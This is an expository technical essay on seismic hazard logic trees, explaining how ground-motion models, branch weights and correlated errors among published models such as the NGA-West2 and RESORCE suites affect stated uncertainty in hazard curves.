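# Backbone ground-motion models and suites of published models in seismic hazard logic trees

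## Ground-motion models, logic trees and the two kinds of uncertainty

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis is the standard method for estimating how often earthquakes will shake a site harder than a given level. Engineers use the results to decide what shaking a building or a nuclear plant must withstand, and governments use them to draw national hazard maps. The calculation combines how often earthquakes of each size happen near the site with how hard the ground shakes when one does. The shaking is estimated with a ground-motion model, an equation that gives the median shaking, and the scatter about it, for a given magnitude, distance and set of site conditions. Older papers call it a ground-motion prediction equation.

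Seismologists have published many ground-motion models, and their predictions differ. For decades, analysts handled this by assigning weights to several published models and running the hazard calculation with all of them. Many now start from one central model, the backbone, and scale it up and down by amounts chosen to represent what they do not know. Which practice is better depends largely on whether the spread among published models is a fair measure of the doubt about future shaking. The same question applies to any field that pools its published models, including quantitative modelling of harm from AI systems.

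### From earthquake rates to a hazard curve

Analysts estimate the rate of earthquakes and the chance that each possible earthquake would produce strong shaking at a site, then combine the two to estimate how often the site will shake strongly. They use this indirect method because measuring that rate with an instrument at the site would take thousands of years, as Baker (2015) points out in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*. According to Stafford (2015), in *Variability and Uncertainty in Empirical Ground-Motion Prediction for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk*, no place has a record long enough to give reliable rates for the rare shaking that engineers usually design for.

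For a single source of earthquakes, such as one fault, the combination is

λ(x) = ν ∬ P(Y > x | m, r) f(m) g(r) dr dm

Here x is a level of shaking, Y is the shaking an earthquake produces at the site, and λ(x) is the average number of times a year that Y exceeds x. The usual measure of shaking is peak ground acceleration, the largest acceleration the ground reaches, in units of g, the acceleration of gravity. The factor ν is the annual rate of earthquakes on the source above some minimum magnitude. Analysts ignore smaller earthquakes because they are too small to matter to engineers. The function f(m) is the probability density of magnitude m among the earthquakes counted in ν, and g(r) is the density of their distance r from the site. The term P(Y > x | m, r) is the probability that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r produces shaking greater than x at the site.

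The integral is a weighted average of that last probability over every magnitude and distance the source can produce. Multiplying f by g assumes that magnitude and distance are independent. If a site has several sources, the analyst adds their λ(x) values. Repeating the sum for many values of x gives the hazard curve, which shows the annual frequency with which shaking exceeds each level.

Seismologists commonly take f(m) from the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, and g(r) from the geometry of the source. The ground-motion model enters only through P(Y > x | m, r). For each magnitude and distance it gives two numbers: μ, the mean of the natural logarithm of the shaking, and σ, the standard deviation of that logarithm. Recorded shaking scatters symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, close to a normal distribution, so

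P(Y > x | m, r) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and e^μ is the median shaking.

Baker works through the simplest possible case, a fault that produces only magnitude 6.5 earthquakes, always 10 km from the site, on average once a century (ν = 0.01). He uses an obsolete ground-motion model from 1979 because its arithmetic fits on one line:

ln(peak ground acceleration) = −0.152 + 0.859 m − 1.803 ln(r + 25), with σ = 0.57

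The median is 0.376 g. By definition, half of the earthquakes exceed it, so the site exceeds 0.376 g at a rate of 0.005 a year. A level of 1 g is 1.72 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. The probability of exceeding it in any one earthquake is 0.044, which gives a rate of 0.00044 a year, or about once in 2,300 years. Baker then adds a second fault, 20 km away, that produces magnitude 7.5 earthquakes at a rate of 0.002 a year. This raises the total rate of exceeding 1 g to 0.00075 a year. The second fault contributes about two-fifths of that total, although it ruptures only a fifth as often as the first.

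If the scatter σ were zero, the first fault would produce exactly 0.376 g at the site every time and would never produce 1 g.

### Scatter and doubt

That scatter, σ, is the aleatory variability. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between 1 and 3 km from the rupture recorded one-second spectral accelerations (the peak response of a simple structure with a natural period of one second) from 0.15 g to more than 1 g. Magnitude reduces a complicated rupture to one number, and distance stands in for everything that affects the waves on their way through the crust, so two records with the same magnitude and distance can differ several-fold. Ground motions in the next earthquake will scatter in the same way, which is why σ belongs inside the hazard integral.

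Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether the model is right. Its μ may be too high or too low for the region and magnitude, or its σ may be too small. More recordings can settle such doubts, and sometimes show that earlier models were off, but they do not remove the scatter. Stafford compares two generations of American models by the same developers, and the changes between them are epistemic rather than random. Between 2008 and 2014, Chiou and Youngs raised their medians by up to about 10 percent and their standard deviation by 15 to 20 percent. Campbell and Bozorgnia markedly lowered their medians for earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 5.5 and increased the scatter there.

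Aleatory variability affects the shape of a single hazard curve, mostly by raising the estimated rates of rare, strong shaking. Epistemic uncertainty produces several hazard curves, and the analyst cannot be certain which is correct.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how far the modeller has simplified the earthquake. Stafford shows this by fitting increasingly complex models to the same 2,406 recordings. The simplest uses magnitude alone. Later ones add distance, the stiffness of the ground near the surface, the direction of slip on the fault and, finally, whether the event was a main shock or an aftershock. The scatter shrinks along the way, and drops most when distance is added and when aftershocks are separated from main shocks. Some of the apparent randomness in the simplest model was therefore the effect of distance, which that model left out.

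Liou and Abrahamson (2024) argue in *Framework for Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for the Ground‐Motion Characterization* that simple models have larger aleatory variability and smaller epistemic uncertainty than complex ones. Adding a physical effect to a model reduces the scatter but adds epistemic uncertainty, because the modeller may have described the effect wrongly. They define aleatory variability as mainly the result of physical behaviour outside the model. Stafford objects to calling all of this aleatory, since a better model could remove some of it. In a hazard calculation, this disagreement matters less than consistency, which requires the analyst to fix the level of simplification and then count each source of uncertainty once.

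Neither category covers effects that nobody has thought of. Stafford borrows the term ontological uncertainty for uncertainty about such effects. Analysts build alternatives only for the parts of a model they believe are relevant, so missing physics adds nothing to the epistemic uncertainty they report, however much it may matter.

### The logic tree

A logic tree represents epistemic uncertainty, and Kulkarni and colleagues proposed its use for seismic hazard in 1984. Wherever the analyst is unsure, the tree divides into branches, one for each alternative model or parameter value. Each branch carries a weight, and the weights at each fork add up to one. In studies for nuclear sites, panels of experts usually assign the weights, following the guidelines of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which Ake, Munson and colleagues (2018) revised in *Updated Implementation Guidelines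 for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

Each path from the root of the tree to a tip follows one option at every fork, giving a complete set of inputs and one hazard curve. OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used hazard program, illustrates this with three dip angles for a fault and two ground-motion models, which make six paths and six curves. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. Real trees can have far too many paths to run, and OpenQuake then draws a random sample of them, choosing heavily weighted branches more often.

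The analyst summarizes the set of curves with a mean hazard curve and percentile curves. The mean curve is the weighted average. At each level of shaking, the analyst multiplies each route's annual rate by the route's weight and adds the results. For a percentile curve, the analyst takes one level of shaking, sorts the routes' rates from lowest to highest and adds up their weights in that order. The rate at which the running total reaches 0.84 is the 84th percentile for that level. Joining these points across all levels gives the 84th-percentile curve, which may follow different routes at different levels. The distance between the 16th and 84th percentile curves is a common measure of a study's stated uncertainty.

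Both summaries treat the weights as probabilities. According to OpenQuake, this assumes that the branches are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. The results also depend on how well the branches cover the possibilities. Bommer (2012), in *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, describes the branches and weights as together representing an underlying continuous distribution. Three or four branches approximate it only coarsely, and the analyst has to decide what that distribution should look like.

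The accepted target for a logic tree, which comes from American nuclear guidance, is to capture the centre, body and range of the technically defensible interpretations. Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues (2014) explain these terms in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*. The centre is the best estimate, such as the ground-motion model that analysts think best represents median shaking in the region. The body is the shape of the alternatives around it, such as the statistical uncertainty of a fitted parameter. The range is the tails, out to the most extreme credible values. A tree can have a sound centre and still be too narrow, and this can't be detected from the output because the mean and percentiles are calculated only from the branches.

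### Three models for one earthquake

Suppose three equally weighted published models give median peak ground accelerations of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.31 g for the same earthquake at the same site. The natural logarithms of these medians, μ, are −1.609, −1.386 and −1.171, with a mean of −1.389 and a weighted standard deviation of 0.18. Seismologists call this standard deviation across the branches σμ (sigma-mu). A σμ of 0.18 means that a typical branch differs from the centre by a factor of about 1.2, up or down.

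To calculate the hazard, we assume one such earthquake a century and an aleatory scatter of 0.57 in all three models, taking both values from the single-fault example. The rates of exceeding 0.5 g are then as follows.

| Median of the model | Chance of exceeding 0.5 g in one earthquake | Annual rate | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 g | 0.054 | 0.00054 | 1,850 years |
| 0.25 g | 0.112 | 0.00112 | 890 years |
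| 0.31 g | 0.201 | 0.00201 | 500 years |
| Mean of the three | 0.122 | 0.00122 | 820 years |

The highest median is about one and a half times the lowest, but its annual rate is nearly four times as large, and more than eight times as large at 1 g. The upper branch has a third of the weight but contributes more than half of the mean rate at 0.5 g and two thirds of it at 1 g. This is typical of mean hazard, which, as Douglas and colleagues note, is highly sensitive to the most severe alternatives in the tree.

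The median curve in this small tree is the middle model's curve, and the 16th and 84th percentile curves, without smoothing, are those of the lowest and highest models. The mean curve lies above the median curve. At a rate of 0.00112 a year, the mean curve gives about 0.515 g and the middle model gives 0.50 g, a difference of 3 percent.

Some studies take the mean of the shaking at each rate instead of the mean of the rates at each level of shaking. Here that would give 0.507 g, and the choice of method hardly matters because the branches are so close together. Douglas and colleagues regard averaging the rates as correct, and add that authors very rarely state which method they used.

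### Why the width of the tree matters

An approximation that Toro published in 2006 gives the size of this effect for any σμ. In the form in which Douglas, in *Capturing geographically-varying uncertainty in earthquake ground motion models*, presents it, the ratio of mean to median shaking at a fixed annual rate is

mean / median = exp(0.5 k σμ²)

where k is the steepness of the hazard curve on logarithmic axes. Values of k generally run from about 1 in areas with few earthquakes to about 4 in areas with many, and they also depend on which part of the curve one reads.

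The formula follows from treating the hazard curve as a straight line on those axes, so that λ(x) is proportional to x^(−k). A branch whose median is higher by a factor e^δ shifts the line sideways, which multiplies the rate at every level by e^(kδ). If δ is normally distributed across the branches with standard deviation σμ, the average multiplier is exp(0.5 k² σμ²). Because the line has steepness k, converting this change in rate back into a change in shaking divides the exponent by k.

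Douglas tabulates the percentage by which the mean then exceeds the median:

| σμ | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.46 | 11 | 24 | 37 | 53 |
| 0.69 | 27 | 61 | 105 | 160 |
| 0.92 | 53 | 134 | 257 | 446 |

The increase depends on the square of σμ, so tripling σμ from 0.23 to 0.69 at k = 3 raises it from 8 percent to 105 percent. An engineer could almost ignore the effect of uncertainty in the median at the smaller value, but at the larger one it more than doubles the design ground motion if the design follows the mean curve. These figures are approximate because real hazard curves bend. In the three-model example, k is about 3 near 0.5 g, and the formula gives an increase of 5 percent, while averaging the curves directly gives 3 percent.

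Toro also observed that epistemic uncertainty raises the mean hazard by the same amount as increasing the aleatory standard deviation from σ₀ to σ₁, where σ₁² = σ₀² + σμ². In the three-model case, the standard deviation increases from 0.57 to 0.60. Moving some uncertainty from the logic tree into the hazard integral, or the other way, therefore barely changes the mean curve. It does change the percentile curves, because they reflect only the uncertainty in the tree.

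The values of σμ in the table are realistic. Douglas compared the medians of many published models for a few earthquake scenarios and found that σμ was lowest, at 0.23, where recordings are plentiful, as in western North America. It reached 0.69 for the biggest earthquakes in subduction zones, where one tectonic plate dives beneath another. He also used Toro's formula in reverse, inferring σμ from the gap between mean and median in finished hazard studies. For the Swiss nuclear site at Mühleberg, a Europe-wide hazard model implied a σμ of 0.18, the same as in the three-model example, which corresponds to a mean about 3 percent above the median. A dedicated study of the Swiss nuclear plants implied 0.41, which corresponds to a mean about 20 percent above the median. This method attributes all of the uncertainty to the ground-motion branches, including any that came from the earthquake sources,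 so both values are probably somewhat high. Even so, the two studies included very different amounts of uncertainty in their logic trees, although both assessed shaking on rock at the same place.

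## What the weight on a published model means

The European hazard model that implied a σμ of only 0.18 at Mühleberg took its ground-motion branches from published models. Douglas describes this as the most common way to fill a ground-motion logic tree. Seismologists disagree about what probabilities the weights on such branches represent. According to the OpenQuake manual, the debate began in 2005 and is still intense.

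### Building the European suite

Delavaud, Cotton and colleagues (2012), in *Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe*, describe how they chose the European branches. The team began with a catalogue of more than 250 published models. It rejected a model if it came from an irrelevant tectonic setting, had not appeared in an international peer-reviewed journal, lacked documentation or had a newer replacement. It also rejected models that did not cover the frequencies engineers need, used an unsuitable equation or had a doubtful statistical fit. Thirty-five models remained: 19 for shallow earthquakes in active regions, eight for subduction zones, six for stable continental interiors, and one each for volcanic zones and for deep earthquakes outside subduction zones. Some predicted the average of the two horizontal components of shaking and others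 the larger one, so the team converted them to a common definition.

Six experts, some of whom had developed ground-motion models themselves, then had five weeks to propose weights. They worked separately and did not know how the models had performed against recordings. The organisers gave them no rules for assigning weights. For active regions, each expert kept between three and ten models. Some used only a few although they thought other models acceptable, while some kept nearly all the models and gave the less favoured ones weights below 0.1. Several asked what the weights were supposed to represent and how the project would use them. Delavaud and colleagues concede that the field had no settled answer.

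Meanwhile, other members of the project tested the models against data. For each model they calculated a score

LLH = −(1/N) Σ log₂ g(xᵢ)

where N is the number of recordings and g(xᵢ) is the probability density that the model gives to recording xᵢ. A low score means that the model made the recordings look likely. The testers converted each score to a weight proportional to 2^(−LLH) and compared it with the weight the model would have if all models counted equally. With 14 models for active regions, the equal weight was 7.1 percent. An Italian model by Bindi and colleagues scored best on 1,533 European recordings, which raised its weight by 68 percent, to 12 percent.

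The table shows these changes for six of the 14 models, along with the final weights for vibration periods up to 3 seconds.

| Model | Main source of data | Change on European recordings (%) | Change on other recordings (%) | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akkar and Bommer | Europe and Middle East | +45 | +29 | 0.35 |
| Cauzzi and Faccioli | Worldwide | +66 | +7 | 0.35 |
| Chiou and Youngs | California and Taiwan | +14 | +26 | 0.20 |
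| Zhao and colleagues | Japan | +26 | +6 | 0.10 |
| Bindi and colleagues | Italy | +68 | +13 | None |
| Boore and Atkinson | California and Taiwan | −50 | +24 | None |

The ranking depended on which set of recordings was used. The European set came mostly from earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 7 and the other set, mainly American and Taiwanese, from magnitudes 6 to 8. The experts' choices also differed from the test results. All six experts had chosen the Boore and Atkinson model, which was left out of the final tree. For subduction zones, the testers had only 65 recordings, all from Greece. The one model that every expert had chosen came last in that test but stayed in the tree with a weight of 0.2. For stable regions, there were too few suitable recordings to run a test.

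There are good reasons to build a tree this way. Every branch has been peer reviewed, and its data and methods are open to inspection. Separate teams also choose different equations, so the branches can differ in how quickly shaking fades with distance or grows with magnitude, as well as in its overall level. Douglas reports that Stewart and colleagues, building a tree for an international hazard project called the Global Earthquake Model, chose subduction models partly because the predicted shaking decays at different rates. A suite is also easy to reproduce, since another analyst needs only the list of equations and weights. Delavaud and colleagues wanted their method to be transparent and reproducible, and they documented the experts' choices and the test results. The judgements are harder to reproduce, since six experts with the same information had already produced six different sets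 of weights.

The choice of models mattered more than their weights. Delavaud and colleagues tried seven sets of weights for active regions, and switching from the preferred set to any other changed the mapped shaking by less than 15 percent on average. The individual models differed much more. In the subduction tests, two of the four selected models gave shaking roughly six times as strong as the other two. Leaving a model out gives it a weight of zero, so selecting the models was already much of the weighting.

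### Exclusive and exhaustive

The weighted average that gives the mean hazard is an application of the law of total probability:

P(E) = Σ P(E | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ)

Here E is the event that shaking exceeds some level, Hᵢ is the hypothesis that branch i is right, and P(Hᵢ) is the branch's weight. The law holds only if exactly one of the hypotheses is true. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, question whether real logic trees can meet this condition.

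Weights that add up to one are not necessarily probabilities, because an analyst can rescale any set of scores to add up to one. Delavaud and colleagues give this warning about their own test-based weights, since the testers scored each model separately and only then made the results sum to one. Their formula uses the average score per recording, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply the likelihoods of all the recordings. The two best models on the European data differed by only 0.018 in average score. If the 1,533 recordings were independent, Bayes' rule would turn that difference into odds of more than 100 million to one in favour of the Italian model. Those odds are not credible, because recordings of the same earthquake are not independent and every model is somewhat wrong. Averaging avoids such extreme odds, but the resulting weights measure relative performance rather than the probability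 that a model is right.

According to Delavaud and colleagues, Scherbaum and Kühn proposed in 2011 that experts assign weights in sequence. An expert who gives the first of three models 0.6 then has 0.4 to divide between the other two. This makes it clear that the weights divide a fixed amount of belief among the models, which is easy to forget when grading each model separately.

Exclusivity is hard to achieve with published models because many of them draw on the same recordings. Douglas makes this objection, as do Boore, Youngs and colleagues in *Construction of a Ground-Motion Logic Tree through Host-to-Target Region Adjustments*. If "right" means exactly right, two equations that predict 0.30 and 0.31 g for the same earthquake do exclude each other, but probably no branch in the tree is right. If "right" means close enough for practical purposes, it is more plausible that some branch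 is right, but the 0.30 and 0.31 g models can both be right at once, so the tree counts much the same possibility twice.

Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, distinguish two versions of exhaustiveness. The strong version requires the tree to cover every possible value, while the weak version requires it to cover those that the scientific community recognises. They find the weak version more natural for a choice between models. An analyst can satisfy it by including every published model that might plausibly apply, but the weights are then probabilities only on the assumption that the right model has been published. Zanetti and colleagues also note that adding models to make the tree more complete makes it more likely that some of them are redundant. Trying to make the branches exhaustive can therefore make them less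 mutually exclusive.

### The best model available

Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, argues that the difficulty arises only for people who think a branch might be true. In his view, models are never true, but some are better than others, and a weight is the probability that a model is the best of those under consideration. Exactly one model must be the best, so the weights meet the condition by definition.

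Bommer objected that if a region has only one published model, that model is certain to be the best available, so it gets a weight of one and the tree shows no epistemic uncertainty about median shaking. Yet the uncertainty may be large. As Douglas points out, a region often has a single model because there are too few data to build more. In the European tree, the team gave a single model a weight of one for volcanic zones, such as the area around Mount Etna, after an analysis of recordings from earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 to 4.5. The σμ for those zones was therefore zero.

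Musson allows that an analyst may be uncertain without being able to express it, and that new information can make this possible. On this view, a second model for Etna would reveal existing doubt rather than create new doubt. This explains why the stated uncertainty can grow as knowledge improves, but it does not help an engineer who needs a hazard curve before the second model exists.

The other factor in the sum, P(E | Hᵢ), is also a problem. If Hᵢ means that model i is the best of the set, this factor should be the chance of strong shaking given that model i is the best, but the hazard program calculates the chance given that model i is correct. Suppose the true median in the three-model example were 0.45 g. The 0.31 g model would be the best of the three, and an analyst could be right to favour it. Yet it gives a 0.20 chance of exceeding 0.5 g in one earthquake, when the true chance would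 be 0.43. Musson's definition gives coherent weights, but the hazard is accurate only if the best model is also close to correct.

### The tree as a sample

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, drop the condition instead of redefining the weights to meet it. They explain why with a coin example. One boy has two coins that land heads with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, and another has three coins with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone picks a boy and one of his coins at random before every throw, the long-run frequency of heads will be 0.54. If someone picks a single coin at the start and keeps throwing it, the frequency will be 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8, not 0.54.

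They argue that seismic hazard is like the single coin because a site has one true rate of strong shaking, which the analyst doesn't know. The mean of the branches almost never equals that rate, so the spread of the branches matters too. Musson and others disagree and hold that the mean hazard is the hazard and that percentile curves have no place in the calculation. A defender of the mean can still reply that 0.54 is the right probability for a bet on the next throw, whichever way the coin was chosen.

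Marzocchi and colleagues treat the branches as a sample from a wider distribution, which they infer from the sample. They call this ensemble modelling. At each level of shaking they take the weighted mean m and variance v of the branches' exceedance probabilities and usually fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are

α = mφ and β = (1 − m)φ, where φ = m(1 − m)/v − 1

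In the three-model example, the chances of exceeding 0.5 g in one earthquake have mean m = 0.122 and variance v = 0.0037, so α is about 3.5 and β about 25. The fitted curve puts roughly a tenth of the probability above the highest model's value and a similar amount below the lowest, so it allows for shaking that none of the three models predicts.

Three values are a weak basis for such a curve. If the three models and the truth were four independent draws from one distribution, the truth would be the highest or lowest of the four, and so outside the models' range, half the time. The fitted curve gives this a probability of only about one fifth, because the method treats the mean and variance of the three values as if they were known exactly. The problem shrinks with more branches. For two Italian cities with 15 branches each, Marzocchi and colleagues put the chance that the truth lies outside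 the branches' range at 13 percent.

The ensemble reading avoids the objections about exclusivity and exhaustiveness, because no branch has to be right and the fitted distribution can cover values between and beyond the branches. It also avoids false certainty where a region has only one model, since a sample of one provides no estimate of spread. But the sample has to be unbiased, and the weights have to account for correlation between models as well as confidence in each. Published models may well fail to meet both conditions, because they are not a random sample of the possible models and their shared data tend to make them similar. Marzocchi and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred distribution will be biased if the analyst ignores this correlation.

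Analysts still need judgement when a logic tree has many branches. Marzocchi and colleagues also examined 7,200 results from one logic tree for California. At Los Angeles a Beta distribution fitted them well, but at Redding, in the north of the state, they fell into two clusters with a gap between them. The results alone cannot establish whether the gap is real. An analyst who believes it is should keep it, while one who thinks the models merely sample two extremes should fill it in.

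### From models to shaking levels

The engineer needs probabilities for levels of shaking, but the analyst assigns them to models. Boore and colleagues call the relationship between the two opaque. Scherbaum's explanation, in *Uncertainties in Seismic Hazard Analysis, High-Dimensional Visualization and Information Theory* (2010), is that analysts usually treat models as mere names. A name does not show whether a model predicts strong or weak shaking, or which other models it resembles, so sensible weights on the models can imply weights on the hazard curves that nobody intended.

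In the European sensitivity tests, for example, one of the seven sets of weights gave 0.40 each to the Cauzzi and Faccioli model and the Chiou and Youngs model, and 0.10 each to the other two. For earthquakes on a fault, the two favoured models predicted the strongest shaking, roughly 60 percent above the others, so 80 percent of the weight was on the stronger pair. For earthquakes spread over an area, the Akkar and Bommer model replaced Cauzzi and Faccioli's in the stronger pair, which then had only 50 percent of the weight. The same weights therefore implied less belief in strong shaking for earthquakes spread over an area than for those on a fault. An expert might have good reasons for that difference, but the weights don't show whether anyone considered it.

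Asking experts to weight the shaking levels directly would remove the mismatch, but Scherbaum objects that people find it hard to say with confidence how strongly they believe in a ground-motion value. He proposes drawing the models as points on a two-dimensional map, with models that predict similar shaking close together, so that experts can see what they are weighting. An analyst can also check afterwards what range of shaking the weights imply, by combining the weighted branches into one composite model and looking at its quantiles, as Scherbaum, Bommer and colleagues do in *Composite ground-motion models and logic trees*.

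### A near copy

The mismatch is easy to see when models are redundant. Suppose the tree contains the three models with medians of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.31 g, and another team publishes a near copy of the 0.31 g model, using the same recordings and almost the same equation. An analyst adds the copy to the tree and gives each of the four models a weight of 0.25.

| | Three models | With the near copy |
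|---|---|---|
| Weight on 0.31 g | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Weighted median | 0.249 g | 0.263 g |
| σμ | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Annual rate of exceeding 0.5 g | 0.00122 | 0.00142 |
| Annual rate of exceeding 1 g | 0.000099 | 0.000124 |

The weighted median, which is the exponential of the weighted mean of μ, rises by about 6 percent. The rate of exceeding 0.5 g rises by 16 percent and the rate of exceeding 1 g by 25 percent. These increases don't reflect any new earthquake recordings or knowledge of the region. Testing the models against data would not correct them, because the copy would score as well as the original and receive the same weight.

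Under Musson's definition, equal weights are a mistake here, because publishing a copy does not make it more likely that the best model lies near 0.31 g. The original and the copy should split the original's weight of one third, with one sixth each, which restores the earlier results. The same correction applies under the ensemble reading, because the two models are almost perfectly correlated.

The correction is easy when the analyst knows that one model is a copy. The European team noticed that a model by Ambraseys and colleagues resembled Akkar and Bommer's, and that one by Tavakoli and Pezeshk resembled an earlier model by Campbell. Neither the Ambraseys model nor the Tavakoli and Pezeshk model entered the final tree. Most cases are less clear, since two models may share half of their recordings and use different equations. Similar predictions don't prove copying. Two teams with separate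 data might agree because both are close to the truth, and their agreement would then be evidence for the predictions. A map like Scherbaum's would still place their models as close together as a model and its copy.

Copies do not always raise the hazard. If all four models had equal weight, a near copy of the 0.25 g model would leave the weighted median almost unchanged but reduce the reported uncertainty, σμ, from 0.18 to 0.15.

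## Why published models differ by less than what is unknown

Most published models are not near copies of one another, but many share recordings, and their developers often discuss each other's work. Models related in these ways tend to err in the same direction. When they do, σμ measures only the part of the error that varies from model to model, so the logic tree understates the uncertainty about the shaking.

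### An error that every model shares

For a given earthquake and site, the error of model i is its μ minus the true μ. We can split it into two parts:

eᵢ = C + Iᵢ

C is common to every model in the suite, and Iᵢ belongs to model i alone. Suppose that each model's error has standard deviation σ and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. Here σ is the likely size of the error in a median, not the aleatory scatter. Since two models have only C in common, the variance of C is ρσ², which leaves (1 − ρ)σ² for Iᵢ.

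The difference between two models is

eᵢ − eⱼ = Iᵢ − Iⱼ

The common error cancels, however large it is. The expected spread between models is therefore

σ√(1 − ρ)

With σ = 0.45 and ρ = 0.8 (illustrative values, not estimates), the spread among the models is 0.20. The common error has a standard deviation of 0.40 but adds nothing to that spread. If the true median were 0.30 g and the common error were −0.40, the models would cluster around 0.20 g, which is a third too low. About two thirds of them would fall between 0.16 and 0.25 g, which an analyst would see as good agreement.

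Adding more models of the same kind hardly improves the average, because averaging reduces their individual errors but not the error they share. The table uses the same illustrative numbers and gives all models equal weight.

| Number of models | Expected σμ | Likely error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
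| 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

For small suites, σμ is below 0.20 because it is calculated from each model's deviation from the suite's own average. A tree centred on the average of five such models would need a σμ of 0.41 to represent the uncertainty in that average, but the spread among the models is only 0.18. In Toro's formula with k = 3, increasing σμ from 0.18 to 0.41 raises the gap between mean and median from 5 to 29 percent.

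The predictions alone are not enough to estimate ρ, the correlation between the models' errors. A spread of 0.20 could come from independent errors of about 0.20, or from errors of about 0.63 with a correlation of 0.9. Telling these cases apart takes outside evidence, such as recordings that the developers did not have, or knowledge of how they built the models.

A suite can also be too wide. With many models, the spread exceeds the likely error of their average whenever ρ is below 0.5. The formula assumes that all the models are equally good, but a few poor ones would widen the spread without adding to what is unknown. Whether a suite understates uncertainty therefore depends on how its models were developed.

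### Shared recordings

The best-documented suite comes from NGA-West2, a project on shallow earthquakes in active regions such as California. The Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center coordinated it, and five teams published models in 2014. All five selected their data from one database of 21,336 recordings from 600 earthquakes (Gregor, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2014, *Comparison of NGA-West2 GMPEs*). Four teams used more than 12,000 recordings each, from more than 300 earthquakes. The fifth model, by Idriss, used more than 7,000 recordings from 160 earthquakes.

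All recordings of one earthquake share whatever was unusual about its source. Suppose a database contains four large earthquakes that, by chance, shook the ground 20 percent less than such earthquakes usually do. Every team that fits an equation to them will predict shaking about 20 percent too weak for large earthquakes. Another thousand recordings of the same four earthquakes would not correct this. For that reason, Douglas thinks the number of earthquakes is often more important than the number of recordings.

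*NGA-West2 Research Project* (Bozorgnia, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2014) reports that the first generation of NGA models, published in 2008, generally overpredicted the shaking from small earthquakes. The project added thousands of recordings to fix this, and the new database has 10,706 from earthquakes of magnitude 3 to 4.5. Four of the five teams then changed how shaking grows with magnitude in their equations. Idriss did not need to, because his model covers only magnitudes of 5 and above. The differences among the 2008 models did not show how large this error was, because the models mostly erred in the same direction.

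Boore and colleagues describe a possible shared error that affects shaking at periods of several seconds. Filtering out noise makes many recordings unusable at these periods. In 2008 Chiou and Youngs noticed that one of their coefficients jumped at the periods where the number of usable recordings dropped. They concluded that the remaining recordings were biased towards strong shaking and smoothed the coefficient to remove the bias. Three other NGA-West2 teams made no such correction, and their models predict systematically stronger shaking at periods above 5 seconds.

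Giving these four models equal weight puts 0.75 on the uncorrected result. Boore and colleagues suggest 0.5 for each alternative as a default. They add that an analyst could favour the corrected version, because the other three models used similar data and are not independent. Three models that may share a bias provide much less evidence than three independent studies would.

Models can also agree because they share data, even when there is little evidence. Only eight of the 300 earthquakes in the data for the Chiou and Youngs model were normal-faulting events, in which the crust stretches and one side of the fault drops. Yet at periods below about one second, three of the four NGA-West2 models that Boore and colleagues compared give similar ratios between the shaking from normal-faulting earthquakes and from strike-slip earthquakes, in which the two sides slide past each other. A European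 model with more normal-faulting data predicts no difference between the two types, but a Greek model with data from more than 50 normal-faulting earthquakes gives a ratio close to that of one of the NGA-West2 models. The American models may well be right, but their agreement adds little evidence beyond the eight earthquakes.

### Developers who confer

The NGA-West2 teams held many joint workshops to present their results and discuss each model's strengths and weaknesses. Bozorgnia and colleagues credit this exchange with greatly improving the database and the research. They also acknowledge that it "may have resulted in a lower epistemic uncertainty" among the models than separate work would have produced. The developers recommended that users add a minimum amount of uncertainty to the published medians.

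Discussion can improve each model and still make the spread a worse guide to the error. In the illustrative example, the standard deviation is 0.20 for the individual errors and 0.40 for the common error. Suppose the workshops expose mistakes and halve the individual errors to 0.10, but nobody questions the assumption behind the common error. The spread between models then falls by half, but the total error of each model falls only from 0.45 to about 0.41, and ρ rises from 0.80 to 0.94. An analyst who judged the improvement by the narrower spread would greatly overestimate it.

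Five European models came from a less coordinated effort. *Comparisons among the five ground-motion models developed using RESORCE* (Douglas, Akkar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the developers started from one archive, RESORCE, but worked in parallel in five countries with limited communication. Two teams fitted equations by standard regression, two let the data determine the shape of the curves, and one combined separate models for the frequency content and duration of the shaking. Differences of a factor of two between the models' medians are not uncommon, except near the centre of the data, around magnitude 6. The models differ more than the first-generation NGA models do, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that the variety of methods may represent the uncertainty better.

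Sparse data, as well as limited communication, may explain the wider spread among the European models. Each uses roughly 1,000 recordings, with an average of three to six per earthquake, while the first-generation NGA models had 13 to 27 per earthquake. Data this sparse would have led to larger differences even if the teams had conferred.

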